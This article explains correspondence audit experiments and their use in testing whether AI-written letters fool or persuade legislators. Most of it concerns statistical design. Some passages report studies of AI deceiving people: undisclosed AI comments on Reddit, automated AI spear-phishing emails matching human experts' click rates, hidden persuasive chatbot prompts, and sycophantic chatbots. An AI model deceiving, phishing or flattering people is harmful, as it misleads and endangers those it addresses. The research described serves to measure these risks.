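# Field audit experiments as evidence of AI persuasion and deception

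## What a correspondence audit is

A correspondence audit is a field experiment, conducted in people's ordinary surroundings rather than in a laboratory or questionnaire. Researchers send messages from invented senders to people who do not know they are in a study, randomly vary one feature of the messages, and compare the responses. Social scientists developed the method to measure discrimination by employers, landlords and public officials. Since 2020, some have used it to test whether text written by an AI model deceives or persuades recipients.

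Asking people that question directly gives poor answers. Someone who has agreed to judge whether a machine wrote a letter reads it more suspiciously than a legislative aide going through the morning's email. People also misreport their own behavior. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, recommends audits for topics on which people give socially acceptable answers in surveys and interviews, and cites a study by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian. Some months after an audit, they telephoned employers who had unknowingly taken part and described to them an applicant much like the one in the audit. The employers said they were far more willing to hire than their callbacks had shown, and their answers showed no difference between white and black applicants.

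An audit records what people do when nobody has asked them to explain it. But the recipients never consent, which is the main ethical objection to the method.

### From paired testers to written applications

Early audits used live testers. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) describes the basic method, in which researchers match a white tester and a minority tester on the characteristics that matter to a transaction, and each tester then inquires about it. Oh and Yinger review four national American studies of this kind in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* Correspondence audits, which are done in writing, are almost as old. Gaddis dates the first to 1969, when two British researchers answered 128 job advertisements with 256 invented applications.

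Live testers have weaknesses that written applications avoid. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that no two testers match in every respect an employer might notice. Testers also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the result they expect. And they are so expensive to hire and train that a few pairs make all the visits, so one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

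In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, usually four to an advertisement. Half carried names common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and half carried names common among black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did.

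The researchers randomly assigned a name to each résumé, so the same résumé sometimes went out as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's. Across thousands of résumés, the schooling, experience and addresses under the two sets of names were nearly identical on average. Any difference in callbacks beyond what chance would produce therefore comes from the names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan call the callback a crude measure because it doesn't show whether the applicant gets the job or what the job pays. They also note that some employers may have missed the racial signal. Both problems are worse when the feature being tested is whether a machine wrote the letter.

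### An email to 4,859 legislators

Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, brought the method to elected officials, and most later audits of politicians resemble theirs. On the first weekend of October 2008, they sent one email each to state legislators in 44 US states. The sender, named either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson, asked whom to call to register to vote and whether he needed to do anything special to vote in future primary elections. The question about primaries mentioned the Democrats, the Republicans or neither party, so there were six versions of the email.

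Butler and Broockman grouped the legislators by state, chamber, party and whether they were up for re-election, then randomly assigned the names within each group. This procedure, called block randomisation, prevents one name from going mostly to, say, Republicans by chance. They measured whether any reply arrived by Election Day, 4 November.

The response rate is the share of messages that get a reply. Butler and Broockman calculated it after excluding the roughly 5% of emails that bounced at once. Of the 4,859 that went through, 2,747 drew a reply, or 56.5%. Among emails that mentioned no party, Jake got replies to 60.5% and DeShawn to 55.3%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a difference that large about four times in a hundred.

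That well-known figure comes from a third of the sample. In the emails that mentioned a party, the two names got replies at practically the same rate overall. Pooling the published rates for all six versions gives a difference of about 1.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance even with nearly 5,000 emails. Butler and Broockman argue that such averages hide opposite reactions, and the breakdown gives them some support. When no party was mentioned, white Democrats answered DeShawn 6.8 points less often and white Republicans 7.6 points less often, while minority Democrats answered him 16.5 points more often. Butler and Broockman rightly caution that the legislators' own race and party were not randomised, so these splits describe who discriminated but don't establish why.

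An audit of this kind compares group averages and cannot show that a particular legislator is prejudiced. The emails went to legislators' addresses, but a staff member may well have written the reply. Each office also got only one email, so nobody knows how an office that answered Jake would have treated DeShawn. For the same reasons, an audit of AI-written letters with this design cannot identify a particular legislator who was fooled.

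### What counts as a normal response rate

*How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 41 such experiments available by early 2016. Of these, 28 were published and 33 took place in the United States. On average, officials answered 53% of messages, ranging from 19% in one experiment on American state legislators to 79% in one on German officials. In the 19 experiments where replies were also graded, officials gave a friendly or helpful reply about 45% of the time.

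Costa then looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with a higher or lower response rate. In her main model, which covers the 31 experiments with complete information, minority senders got replies less often by about 9 percentage points, and elected officials replied less often than unelected ones by about 18. She detected no difference based on how long researchers waited for replies, the level of government, the country (the United States or elsewhere), or whether the sender asked for a service or raised a policy matter.

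The null result on policy mail is the least reliable of these, and it matters most for AI-written letters, which have tended to argue for policies. Costa ran a second model that gives each study its own baseline. In that model, the reply rate was 25 points higher for service requests than for policy messages, and 10 points lower for requests to officials below the national level. The model fits its 31 data points almost perfectly, which suggests that each estimate rests on very little independent information. Costa warns that a moderator may matter without reaching statistical significance in such a small collection. The penalty for writing about policy is best treated as unknown, and it could be large.

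The range of response rates across experiments is more useful than the average. American state legislators answered 19% of messages in one experiment and about 60% in another. Costa left out a Swedish study because Swedish law obliges officials to reply, and nearly all of them did. If legislators answered 20% of a batch of AI-written letters, we could not tell whether that rate was high or low without comparing it with the rate for other letters sent to the same kind of office at the same time.

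### Changing the author instead of the sender

*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings commentary by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, describes an experiment they ran in 2020. They also emailed legislators and counted the replies, but they varied whether the emails were written by students or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The students' emails were the human baseline, which is the human-written messages (or, in other studies, the human performance) that the AI is compared with. The response gap is the response rate to the human-written emails minus the response rate to the AI-written ones.

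Varying the author instead of the name alters the logic of the experiment. DeShawn Jackson's name is visible at the bottom of the email, but an AI-written letter has no such label, so authorship can affect the reader only through the wording. Changing the author also replaces the whole letter, including its arguments, tone, length and mistakes, while changing a name leaves the other words in place. A legislator who ignores the AI's letter may have recognized that AI wrote it, or may just have found it dull. The gap in response rates also depends on the quality of the human writers, since a professional lobbyist would set a different baseline from an undergraduate.

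In an authorship audit, the worrying result is little or no difference between the groups, rather than a large one as in a discrimination audit. Showing this convincingly takes more data and a different statistical test than showing that a difference exists.

Political scientists had used response rates to measure how well officials serve their constituents. Kreps and Kriner used them to measure how credible each type of email was, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer a message that was clearly robotic or nonsensical. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the discrimination audits did not need it, because unequal service is itself the harm they set out to measure.

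### Four claims that often run together

Writers on AI persuasion tend to slide between four different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- The text passes as human. The relevant outcome is the recipient's belief about who wrote it, which researchers can get by asking, or less reliably from signs of suspicion in what the recipient writes back.
- The text gets a response. The response rate measures this directly.
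- The text changes a belief. Researchers have to measure the belief, and compare it with the beliefs of similar people who did not get the text.
- The text changes an action. Researchers have to count the action that the text was meant to produce, such as a click, a donation or a vote.

Most evidence on belief comes from survey experiments, in which consenting and usually paid participants read a message or talk to a chatbot and then report their views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, in which AI models from four companies outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Some survey experiments also ask what participants intend to do. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) describes a study about presidential candidates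 in which researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot arguing for one side, then measured their opinions and voting intentions. These intentions are still self-reported, and Pager and Quillian's telephone survey of employers shows how much self-reports can differ from behaviour.

The clearest examples of measuring action itself come from phishing, the practice of sending fraudulent messages to get recipients to follow a link or hand over information. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) recorded click rates of 12% for a control group, 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for fully automated AI emails. The study had only 101 participants across four groups, so the exact match between human and AI rates is weak evidence that the two are equally effective. But it did measure the action that a phishing email is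 meant to produce. A reply to a letter about gun control is also an action, but the action requested in the letter is a vote on a bill.

A letter can get a reply, pass as human-written or persuade its reader, and it may succeed at one of these and fail at another. An office may answer a letter it suspects, out of courtesy or habit, or ignore one it never doubted. More than two-fifths of the emails Butler and Broockman sent in 2008 went unanswered, when recipients had no reason to suspect that a machine had written them. A reader can also recognise that an AI wrote a letter and still find its argument good.

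The GPT-3 letters experiment counted replies, a point that published accounts often skip over. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, cite it as showing that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" machine-generated from human-generated messages. Their next sentence refers to the "persuasive impacts" of such messages, so they treat a reply first as a failure of detection and then as a change of mind. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites the same experiment when it says research suggests that officials cannot discern AI-written mail. Gothamist makes the claim in its headline, *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. All of them may be right about legislators, but a reply rate alone does not establish it.

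### Related field experiments

Few true correspondence audits of AI-written text exist, so much of the field evidence comes from similar designs. The closest is simulated phishing, in which researchers also send messages under false pretences, but count clicks instead of replies and often use different text for every recipient. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues looked up personal information about their 7,700 participants from their email addresses. An audit would normally hold such details constant or vary them at random.

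Experiments on internet forums use public arguments instead of private mail. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, researchers posted AI-written comments without disclosing that AI wrote them. Users of the forum state an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and publicly mark the comments that changed their minds. These marks are a much more direct measure of belief than a legislator's reply, but unlike legislators' offices, the users who give them have asked for counterarguments.

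Chatbot experiments are the least like an audit. Participants usually know they are in a study, and the chatbot replies to what they write over several turns, so there is no fixed message to compare with a human-written one. Chatbot experiments that measure opinions in a questionnaire afterwards are survey experiments. A chatbot study counts as a field experiment when people encounter the bot while doing something they would be doing anyway. In these studies, some people assigned to the bot may never use it.

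## How an audit of AI-written messages is designed

An audit of AI-written messages follows the same steps as Butler and Broockman's test with Jake and DeShawn, but researchers must also produce two sets of texts, one written by people and one by a model. This added step is the hardest to get right, but a mistake at any step can create a response gap or hide one.

The ordinary steps of an audit are easiest to see in a recent one that did not test AI authorship. In *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) emailed scientists as invented PhD students and asked for research data. They varied the student's name and nationality, the country and rank of the student's university, and the purpose of the request. A white English student got more replies than a black South African one. (The paper dates from 2025, but its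 current version includes this audit, which ran in January and February 2026.)

### Recipients, sender and request

Ibrahim and colleagues took their recipients from 16,000 articles in four journals that each stated data were available upon request. Of the 16,000 emails, 2,497 bounced. Random assignment spreads dead addresses evenly across conditions, so they don't bias the comparison. Duplicate recipients are a bigger problem, because one person may receive two versions and notice. For a companion audit of requests for paywalled papers, the same team removed repeated corresponding authors, which cut its list from 67,033 articles to 33,741.

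The recipient list and the channel together determine what an audit measures. Zhang (2020), in *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, sent invented pitch emails to more than 17,000 investors, and points out that good startups rarely raise money by writing to strangers. The replies therefore mostly show how investors treat struggling startups. Similarly, results from an audit that sends legislators letters from unknown constituents may not apply to letters from donors or local organisations.

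The invented sender needs a name, an email account and usually a few personal details, any of which can affect the response. In the data-request audit, "James Whitfield" and "Kabelo Molefe" each had one Gmail account. If spam filters flagged more messages from one account, the result would look like discrimination. An authorship audit can easily avoid this problem if every invented sender sends equal numbers of human-written and AI-written letters.

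The sender's identity also has to match what the letter says. Kreps and Kriner's Brookings commentary on their GPT-3 experiment describes an AI-written email from Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter." A legislator who didn't reply because of that mismatch may have suspected a prank rather than a machine. Kreps and Kriner also advise offices to look for details about the district, which a constituent would normally mention. If only the human writers include such details, the difference in response rates partly reflects whether the sender seems to live in the district.

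The message can ask for help or express an opinion. Of the 41 experiments in Costa's meta-analysis, 34 used requests for help. In a 2008 American survey she cites, however, over 91% of respondents had contacted their representative to express an opinion and fewer than 6% to get help with the federal bureaucracy. A request for help gives the recipient a clearer reason to answer than an opinion does, but it is short and formulaic, so a person and a model will write nearly the same thing. An opinion letter leaves more room for the writing to differ.

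### What "AI-written" includes

An audit of AI-written messages tests texts that a particular model produced from a particular prompt, perhaps with examples to imitate, and that people may then have selected or edited. Changing the model, prompt, examples, selection or editing could change the response rate, so no audit tests AI writing in general.

Small differences in a prompt can have large effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with two hidden chatbot prompts, one favouring a universal basic income and one opposing it. In the first draft, the chatbot raised the subject in 8 of 40 test conversations under the favourable prompt and 2 of 40 under the opposing one. The fourfold ratio is imprecise with so few conversations, but if it had persisted, one side would have had far more chances to persuade. The researchers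 used an automatic method to rewrite a template shared by both prompts, and scored the candidates on balance, frequency and naturalness. In 100 new tests, the rates were 30% and 23%, respectively. A letter audit needs similar trials before any letters are sent, with checks on length, factual claims and how often the model argues for the wrong side.

The examples given to a model also affect the messages it writes. Kreps and Kriner's undergraduates wrote advocacy letters on six issues, and GPT-3 received those letters as examples before a prompt such as "write a right-wing letter on gun control." The students' letters therefore served as both the human baseline and examples for the AI letters, which makes the two sets more alike than if GPT-3 had received only the prompt. This is a sensible way to imitate what a competent lobbying campaign might do, but it tests something narrower than whether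 GPT-3 can write like a constituent.

An audit's results may also depend on whether a person screens the AI's drafts. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) studied people answering email on their phones. Users of a tool that drafted whole replies accepted about 72% of the first drafts and otherwise asked for another. They edited 22% of the emails by hand before sending them, so even casual use of AI involves some screening. An auditor who sends every draft, including those with obvious errors, measures unsupervised automation. If a person picks the best of ten drafts, the audit measures a process that takes more work and is probably more successful. Both are worth studying, but the researchers should report how many drafts they generated for each letter they sent, and what they changed.

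### Who writes the human baseline

The choice of human writers can change even the sign of the response gap. Suppose, using invented rates, that the same AI-written letters are compared with letters from three groups of people, and that the AI letters get replies from 15% of offices. If hurried students get 13%, the gap is −2 points and the AI seems better than people. If students who take more care get 17%, the gap is +2 points, and if professional lobbyists get 20%, it is +5 points.

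The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Researchers who want to know whether a campaign could replace its paid writers with a model should hire such writers and give them the usual time and pay. The natural baseline for testing whether offices can tell AI-written mail from constituents' mail is a set of real constituent letters, with their digressions and spelling mistakes. Students pretending to be constituents are cheap to hire and easy to instruct, but their messages don't provide either baseline.

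Researchers also have to decide how closely to match the two sets of letters. If the students write 300 words and the model writes 150, any difference in results may be due to length. But the model may tend to write short or bland letters, and forcing both sets to the same length and the same list of arguments removes part of what is being studied. Matching on issue, position and request seems the minimum. If the budget allows, it is probably best to run both a loosely matched comparison and a tightly matched one.

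Human-written messages are now harder to collect for comparison because people write with AI. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applied AI-detection software to a sample of petitions from before and after the platform added a writing tool. The software labelled 9.4% of the earlier petitions and 53.3% of the later ones as AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, so some or all of the 9.4% may be false alarms. Still, a researcher who used the later petitions as a "human" baseline would have been comparing AI text largely with other AI text, which pushes the difference in responses towards zero. Supervised writing sessions avoid this problem but are less realistic.

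### Why one letter per condition is not enough

An audit that sends one human-written letter to 5,000 offices and one AI-written letter to another 5,000 would measure the difference between those two letters precisely, but it would show very little about how human and AI writing differ in general. The human letter might happen to be dull, for example. Adding offices wouldn't fix this, because they would get the same two letters.

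The arithmetic is simple. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the true response rates of different letters by the same kind of author, *k* the number of letters in each condition, *n* the number of recipients in each condition, and *p* the average response rate. If each recipient gets one letter, the standard error of the response gap, as an estimate about the two kinds of author, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{k} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

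Only the second term shrinks as the number of recipients grows. Suppose that letters differ by 4 points (*s*), that 15% get replies and that each condition has 5,000 recipients. With one letter per condition, the standard error is 5.7 points, so a gap of 5 points or more could easily appear even if the true gap were zero. The standard error falls to 1.9 points with 10 letters per condition and to 1.1 with 50. An analysis that ignores which letter each office received would give a standard error of 0.7 points in every case, which is far too small when each condition has only one letter.

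The 50 letters should also differ in substance. A model that answers one prompt 50 times may use the same opening and the same two arguments nearly every time. Those letters represent that prompt well, but a claim about the model requires several prompts, and a claim about AI writing requires several models. The human letters should likewise come from several writers, since 50 letters by two students represent only those two students' writing.

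### Assigning one message or several

An audit has to randomize when messages are sent as well as who receives them. Zhang found that in March 2020, early in the pandemic, investors spent 24% less time on pitch emails from senders with Asian names than on those from senders with white names, and that this pattern reversed from April. If one kind of email had gone out mainly in March and the other in April, the effect of timing would have been confounded with the effect of the feature being tested. To avoid this problem, Ibrahim and colleagues sent their requests for paywalled papers in batches that rotated across weeks.

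Kreps and Kriner write in their commentary that their program sent human and AI emails "alternately". They also call the sending random, so "alternately" may only be loose wording. Strict alternation is not randomisation. If the list alternated between the two members for each district, for example, every senior member could get the same version.

Researchers can send each office one message or several. If each office gets only one, one condition may by chance get more of the offices that answer everything. Sending every office both a human-written and an AI-written letter makes the estimate more precise for the same number of offices, because an office's general willingness to answer affects both conditions equally and cancels out. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, an average of between four and five each.

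Sending several messages to one office can cause interference, which means that one message affects the response to another. The usual analysis assumes there is none. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, formally state the assumption that whether a legislator opens or answers an email depends only on the version sent to that legislator, whatever the others receive. Several messages to one office make this assumption less plausible. An aide who spots one absurd letter may distrust the next four, including those the students wrote. Replies to the human letters would then fall along with replies to the AI letters, and the response gap would shrink. This error is serious when a small gap is the alarming result.

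Tiredness can also affect one condition more than another. In a separate experiment, Zhang asked investors to rate a series of startup profiles they knew were hypothetical. Their ratings of women-led startups declined as they went on, and by the end they were 16.67% less likely to want to contact a woman-led startup than a similar one led by men. Legislative aides do a different task, but if tiredness affected them in a similar way, the average over all positions could differ from the result for a first message, even with the order randomised.

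The best check for interference between messages is to compare offices on their first message only, since no earlier message to the same office could have affected the response. In Kreps and Kriner's experiment, that would leave about 22% of the emails. Long intervals between messages, different senders and different issues also reduce interference. Sending one message per office doesn't rule it out completely, because aides share offices and talk to one another.

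### From sending to opening

An email can fail at several points before anyone judges its wording, and the response rate depends on which failures researchers count. In the data-request audit the numbers were:

| Stage | Emails | Replies as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 16,000 | 11.3% |
| Delivered | 13,503 | 13.4% |
| Opened | 6,981 | 26.0% |
| Answered | 1,813 | – |

All three percentages describe the same 1,813 replies. "Delivered" means only that the email did not bounce, so it includes mail in the spam folder, which can be a large share. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) reports that about 64,000 of 480,000 emailed survey invitations bounced. When the researchers asked five recipients they knew professionally, four had the invitation in their spam folder.

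Spam filtering lowers response rates, but the comparison between conditions stays fair if the filter affects both equally. Because filters examine wording, they could plausibly treat AI and human letters differently, which would bias the comparison. Suppose researchers send 10,000 letters of each kind, 8,000 of each are delivered, and the filter puts 10% of the delivered human letters and 30% of the delivered AI letters in the spam folder. Recipients open half of the letters that reach the inbox and answer a quarter of those they open, whoever wrote them.

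| | Human-written | AI-written | Response gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the inbox | 7,200 | 5,600 | |
| Opened | 3,600 | 2,800 | |
| Answered | 900 | 700 | |
| Share of sent | 9% | 7% | 2 points |
| Share of delivered | 11.25% | 8.75% | 2.5 points |
| Share of opened | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Readers in this example make no distinction, yet two of the three figures show a gap. If the mail servers had instead bounced the extra 1,600 AI letters, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.3 points as a share of delivered mail but stayed at 2 points as a share of sent mail.

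Comparing replies as a share of opened letters is fair here only because the filter caught letters regardless of who would have answered them. Suppose that half the people who would open a letter work behind strict filters and answer 15% of the letters they open, whether AI or human, while the other half answer 35%. If the strict filters stop half of the AI letters and none of the human ones, more of the AI letters that get through go to the people who answer more often. Replies then come to 28% of opened AI letters and 25% of opened human letters, so the AI appears to write better letters even though each group answers both kinds at the same rate.

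The data-request audit shows how much the base can matter in practice. Adding up Ibrahim and colleagues' results by sender, recipients opened 49% of Whitfield's delivered emails and 53% of Molefe's. Whitfield nevertheless got replies to 14.2% of delivered emails and Molefe to 11.2%, a difference of 3 points. As a share of opened emails, the difference is nearly 8 points. About 6 of those points are what the 3-point difference becomes when the base is roughly half as large, and the other 2 come from the unequal open rates. (The tables by condition contain only 1,632 of the 1,813 replies, so these figures are approximate. The paper's main text gives 14.7% and 12.1%, which it describes as shares of emails sent, though they match the number delivered.)

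Nobody knows why Molefe's emails had the higher open rate. His name may have drawn attention, or filters may have caught more of Whitfield's emails. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish filtered emails from those that recipients overlooked or ignored. They rightly base their main analysis on all the emails rather than only the opened ones, since recipients see the sender's name before deciding whether to open an email. This analysis estimates an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition whether or not the person saw the message.

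Measures of whether an email was opened are unreliable. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2026), in *Navigating the mismeasurement of intermediary variables in message-based experiments*, explain that researchers usually embed a tiny invisible image in the email and record when the recipient's software downloads it. Security scanners can download the image when nobody has read the email, and privacy software can block it when somebody has. They consider the scanners manageable, because an "opening" at the instant of delivery indicates a scanner, but they see no simple remedy for the blocking.

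An analysis of opened mail is valid only if everything visible before opening is the same in both conditions, so that the version can't influence who opens it. Dividing the overall gap between conditions by the share of people who opened the message then gives the effect among openers, a type of complier average causal effect. In Bryant Moy's experiment on public-records requests to city executives, one version lowered the reply rate by about 7 percentage points, and at least 78% of recipients had opened the email. The reduction among openers was therefore between about 7 and 9 points.

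An authorship audit can come close to meeting this condition by using identical senders and subject lines, but it is easy to overlook the preview text. Many email programs show the first words of a message in the inbox. In the gun-control letters that Kreps and Kriner published, the AI's began "I hope this letter finds you well" and the student's began "I was recently appalled". Giving every letter the same first sentence would solve the problem but would make the letters slightly more alike.

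Spam filtering is harder to equalise. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), a study that contacted website owners about legal compliance, each of three senders used a different mail server. Similar bounce rates gave the researchers some reassurance, but bounce rates don't measure how many messages go to spam folders. Test accounts are more informative. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022) used 66 of them, 22 at each of three email services, to look for political bias in filtering. Auditors could send both sets of letters to such accounts beforehand and count how many land in spam. The results would be only a guide, since a legislature may run its own filter and real accounts have years of history that new ones lack.

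### Waiting for replies and coding them

Ibrahim and colleagues stopped collecting replies to their data requests on 11 February 2026, a week after sending the last email and more than five weeks after the first. They acknowledge that this may understate response rates. In the experiments for which Costa could find the waiting period, the median was 78 days and the range was 14 to 280. A short wait is harmless if both kinds of letter draw replies at the same speed. But if aides set doubtful letters aside and answer them after the cutoff, the researchers will count those late replies as refusals and overstate the gap in response rates.

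The next step is to remove automatic replies, which would otherwise count as responses even though no person wrote them. The data-request audit discarded 171, mostly out-of-office notices and similar messages. It is still useful to count automatic replies by condition, because a large difference suggests that one set of letters was reaching fewer inboxes.

The remaining replies need to be read. Gothamist reports that one legislator answered the GPT-3 letter from the single father by asking, "Is your name Rebecca?" That reply would be scored as a success for the AI in a simple count, although the legislator had noticed that something was wrong. A coding scheme should therefore have separate categories for suspicion, form letters and substantive answers.

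Two people should code every reply independently. In the data-request audit, two annotators sorted replies into positive, conditional and negative. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.964, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two coders can agree because they share an expectation, so they should also be blind to which version each recipient got. Email replies usually quote the original message, which could reveal the version in an authorship audit, so someone else has to delete the quoted text first. Even then, a reply may mention a detail that reveals the version.

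*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) explains that comparing the quality of replies only among people who replied undoes the randomisation, because the version they received affected who replied. If AI letters get answers only from the friendliest offices, those answers will look friendlier on average. Seven of the 20 legislative audits Coppock examined from Costa's collection made this mistake. His remedy is to keep everyone in the analysis and score every non-reply as "not friendly". In an audit of election officials by White, Nathan and Faller, Latino senders got friendly answers 3.5 points less often when only repliers were compared, a difference that was not statistically significant. With everyone included, the difference was 6.1 points and significant.

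These decisions leave researchers a lot of room to choose whatever gives the most striking result, so they should preregister them by publishing a plan before they see the data. For an authorship audit, the plan should include the letters and specify the base for the response rate, the waiting period, the coding rules and what counts as a negligible gap. It can also specify when to apply a correction. In the chatbot study on basic income, the researchers planned to reweight their data for dropouts only if a test found that dropping out differed between groups at the 5% level. Neither of their two tests did, so they reported no reweighted estimates. Researchers can still change a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to adjust their paywalled-paper results for recipients' race and gender, which software would infer from names. They found the software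 too unreliable for names from around the world, so they dropped the adjustment and disclosed this.

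## Sample size, power and evidence of no difference

Before sending any messages, researchers have to decide how many they need, based mainly on the smallest response gap they want to detect. Authorship audits need unusually large samples because researchers can't distinguish a gap of zero from a moderate one with a small sample.

If researchers ran the same audit many times, the measured gap would vary from run to run, because chance decides which offices get which letters. The standard error is the standard deviation of those measured gaps, or roughly how far a single run tends to land from the truth. With *n* messages in each group and true response rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is approximately

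$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of runs of the experiment. If the interval excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant.

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant gap when a true gap of a given size exists. Many disciplines aim for 80%, according to EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments on governance. To be significant, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of runs, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. This is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with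 a stated probability. Setting the gap equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the number of messages needed per group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

In Kreps and Kriner's GPT-3 experiment, legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. For those rates, the term in square brackets is 0.273 and the squared gap is 0.000361, so *n* is about 5,900 messages per group. Detecting the same 1.9-point gap near a 53% response rate, the average in Costa's meta-analysis, would take about 10,800 per group, because replies are least predictable when about half of recipients answer. Halving the gap roughly quadruples either number.

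These sample sizes, and the intervals for the GPT-3 letters below, are simplified calculations from the two rounded response rates, not published results. They assume that the emails were split evenly between the two groups and that each email is an independent observation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of chatbots that flatter their users, includes a similar calculation. Standard software gave 796 observations per condition for detecting a difference between 50% and 57%, and the formula above gives 792. The study describes its figure as an approximate planning benchmark because its data contained repeated measurements.

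In Butler and Broockman's audit, the pooled gap in response rates between Jake and DeShawn was 1.8 percentage points. With about 2,430 emails per name and a response rate of 56.5%, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points, so a true gap of 1.8 points would usually have gone undetected.

The number of legislators also limits sample size. Kreps and Kriner wrote to roughly 7,200 legislators. With one email each, there would be 3,600 legislators per group and a minimum detectable effect of 2.4 points, which is larger than the gap they found. Sending several emails to each office avoids this limit but introduces the interference described earlier.

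### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

In the phishing experiment where AI and expert emails both had a 54% click rate, each group had only about 25 people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) concluded in an earlier paper on that experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, that the AI emails performed "on par" with those of the experts. But for two groups of 25 with click rates near 50%, the simple formula gives a 95% interval of about 28 percentage points either side of the observed difference, so the AI emails could have been much better or much worse than the experts'.

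Heiding and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a large effect, and it was big enough to show that the AI emails got more clicks than the control group's email. But if one group's true click rate was 54%, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate in another group only if that rate was about 19% or less.

A non-significant result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference, and they may be just as unsurprising if there were a large one. Researchers often misinterpret such results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated it as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a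 real effect.

Researchers who send too few résumés in a discrimination audit may overlook discrimination, while those who send too few letters in an authorship audit may announce that AI writes as well as people do. The fewer letters they send, the more likely they are to reach that conclusion.

### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that a gap is negligible. Researchers first choose a margin, the size below which they would regard a gap as negligible. They then assume that the true gap is at least that large and test that assumption against the data. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for a gap at least as large as the margin in favour of human letters and one for a gap at least that large in favour of AI letters. If researchers can reject both possibilities, the true gap is probably smaller than the margin.

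Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, applies the same rule more simply by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, recommended such intervals to political scientists, who often cited a non-significant estimate as evidence of "no effect".

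Kreps and Kriner sent about 16,200 emails per group, so the standard error of their 1.9-point gap is about 0.41 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.7 points, so the gap is distinguishable from zero. The 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 2.6, inside a margin of 3 points, so the gap is also smaller than 3 points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a large sample can measure a small effect precisely enough to show both that it exists and that it is too small to matter.

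The table shows how the conclusion changes with the measured gap and the number of messages, for a margin of 3 points. The 1.9-point gap appears twice, and the other gaps are invented.

| Measured gap | Messages per group | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16,200 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.0 | Smaller than 3 points, possibly zero |
| 1.9 | 16,200 | 1.1 to 2.7 | 1.2 to 2.6 | Smaller than 3 points, but not zero |
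| 4.0 | 2,700 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 | Not zero, possibly larger than 3 points |
| 1.9 | 2,700 | −0.1 to 3.9 | 0.2 to 3.6 | Undecided |

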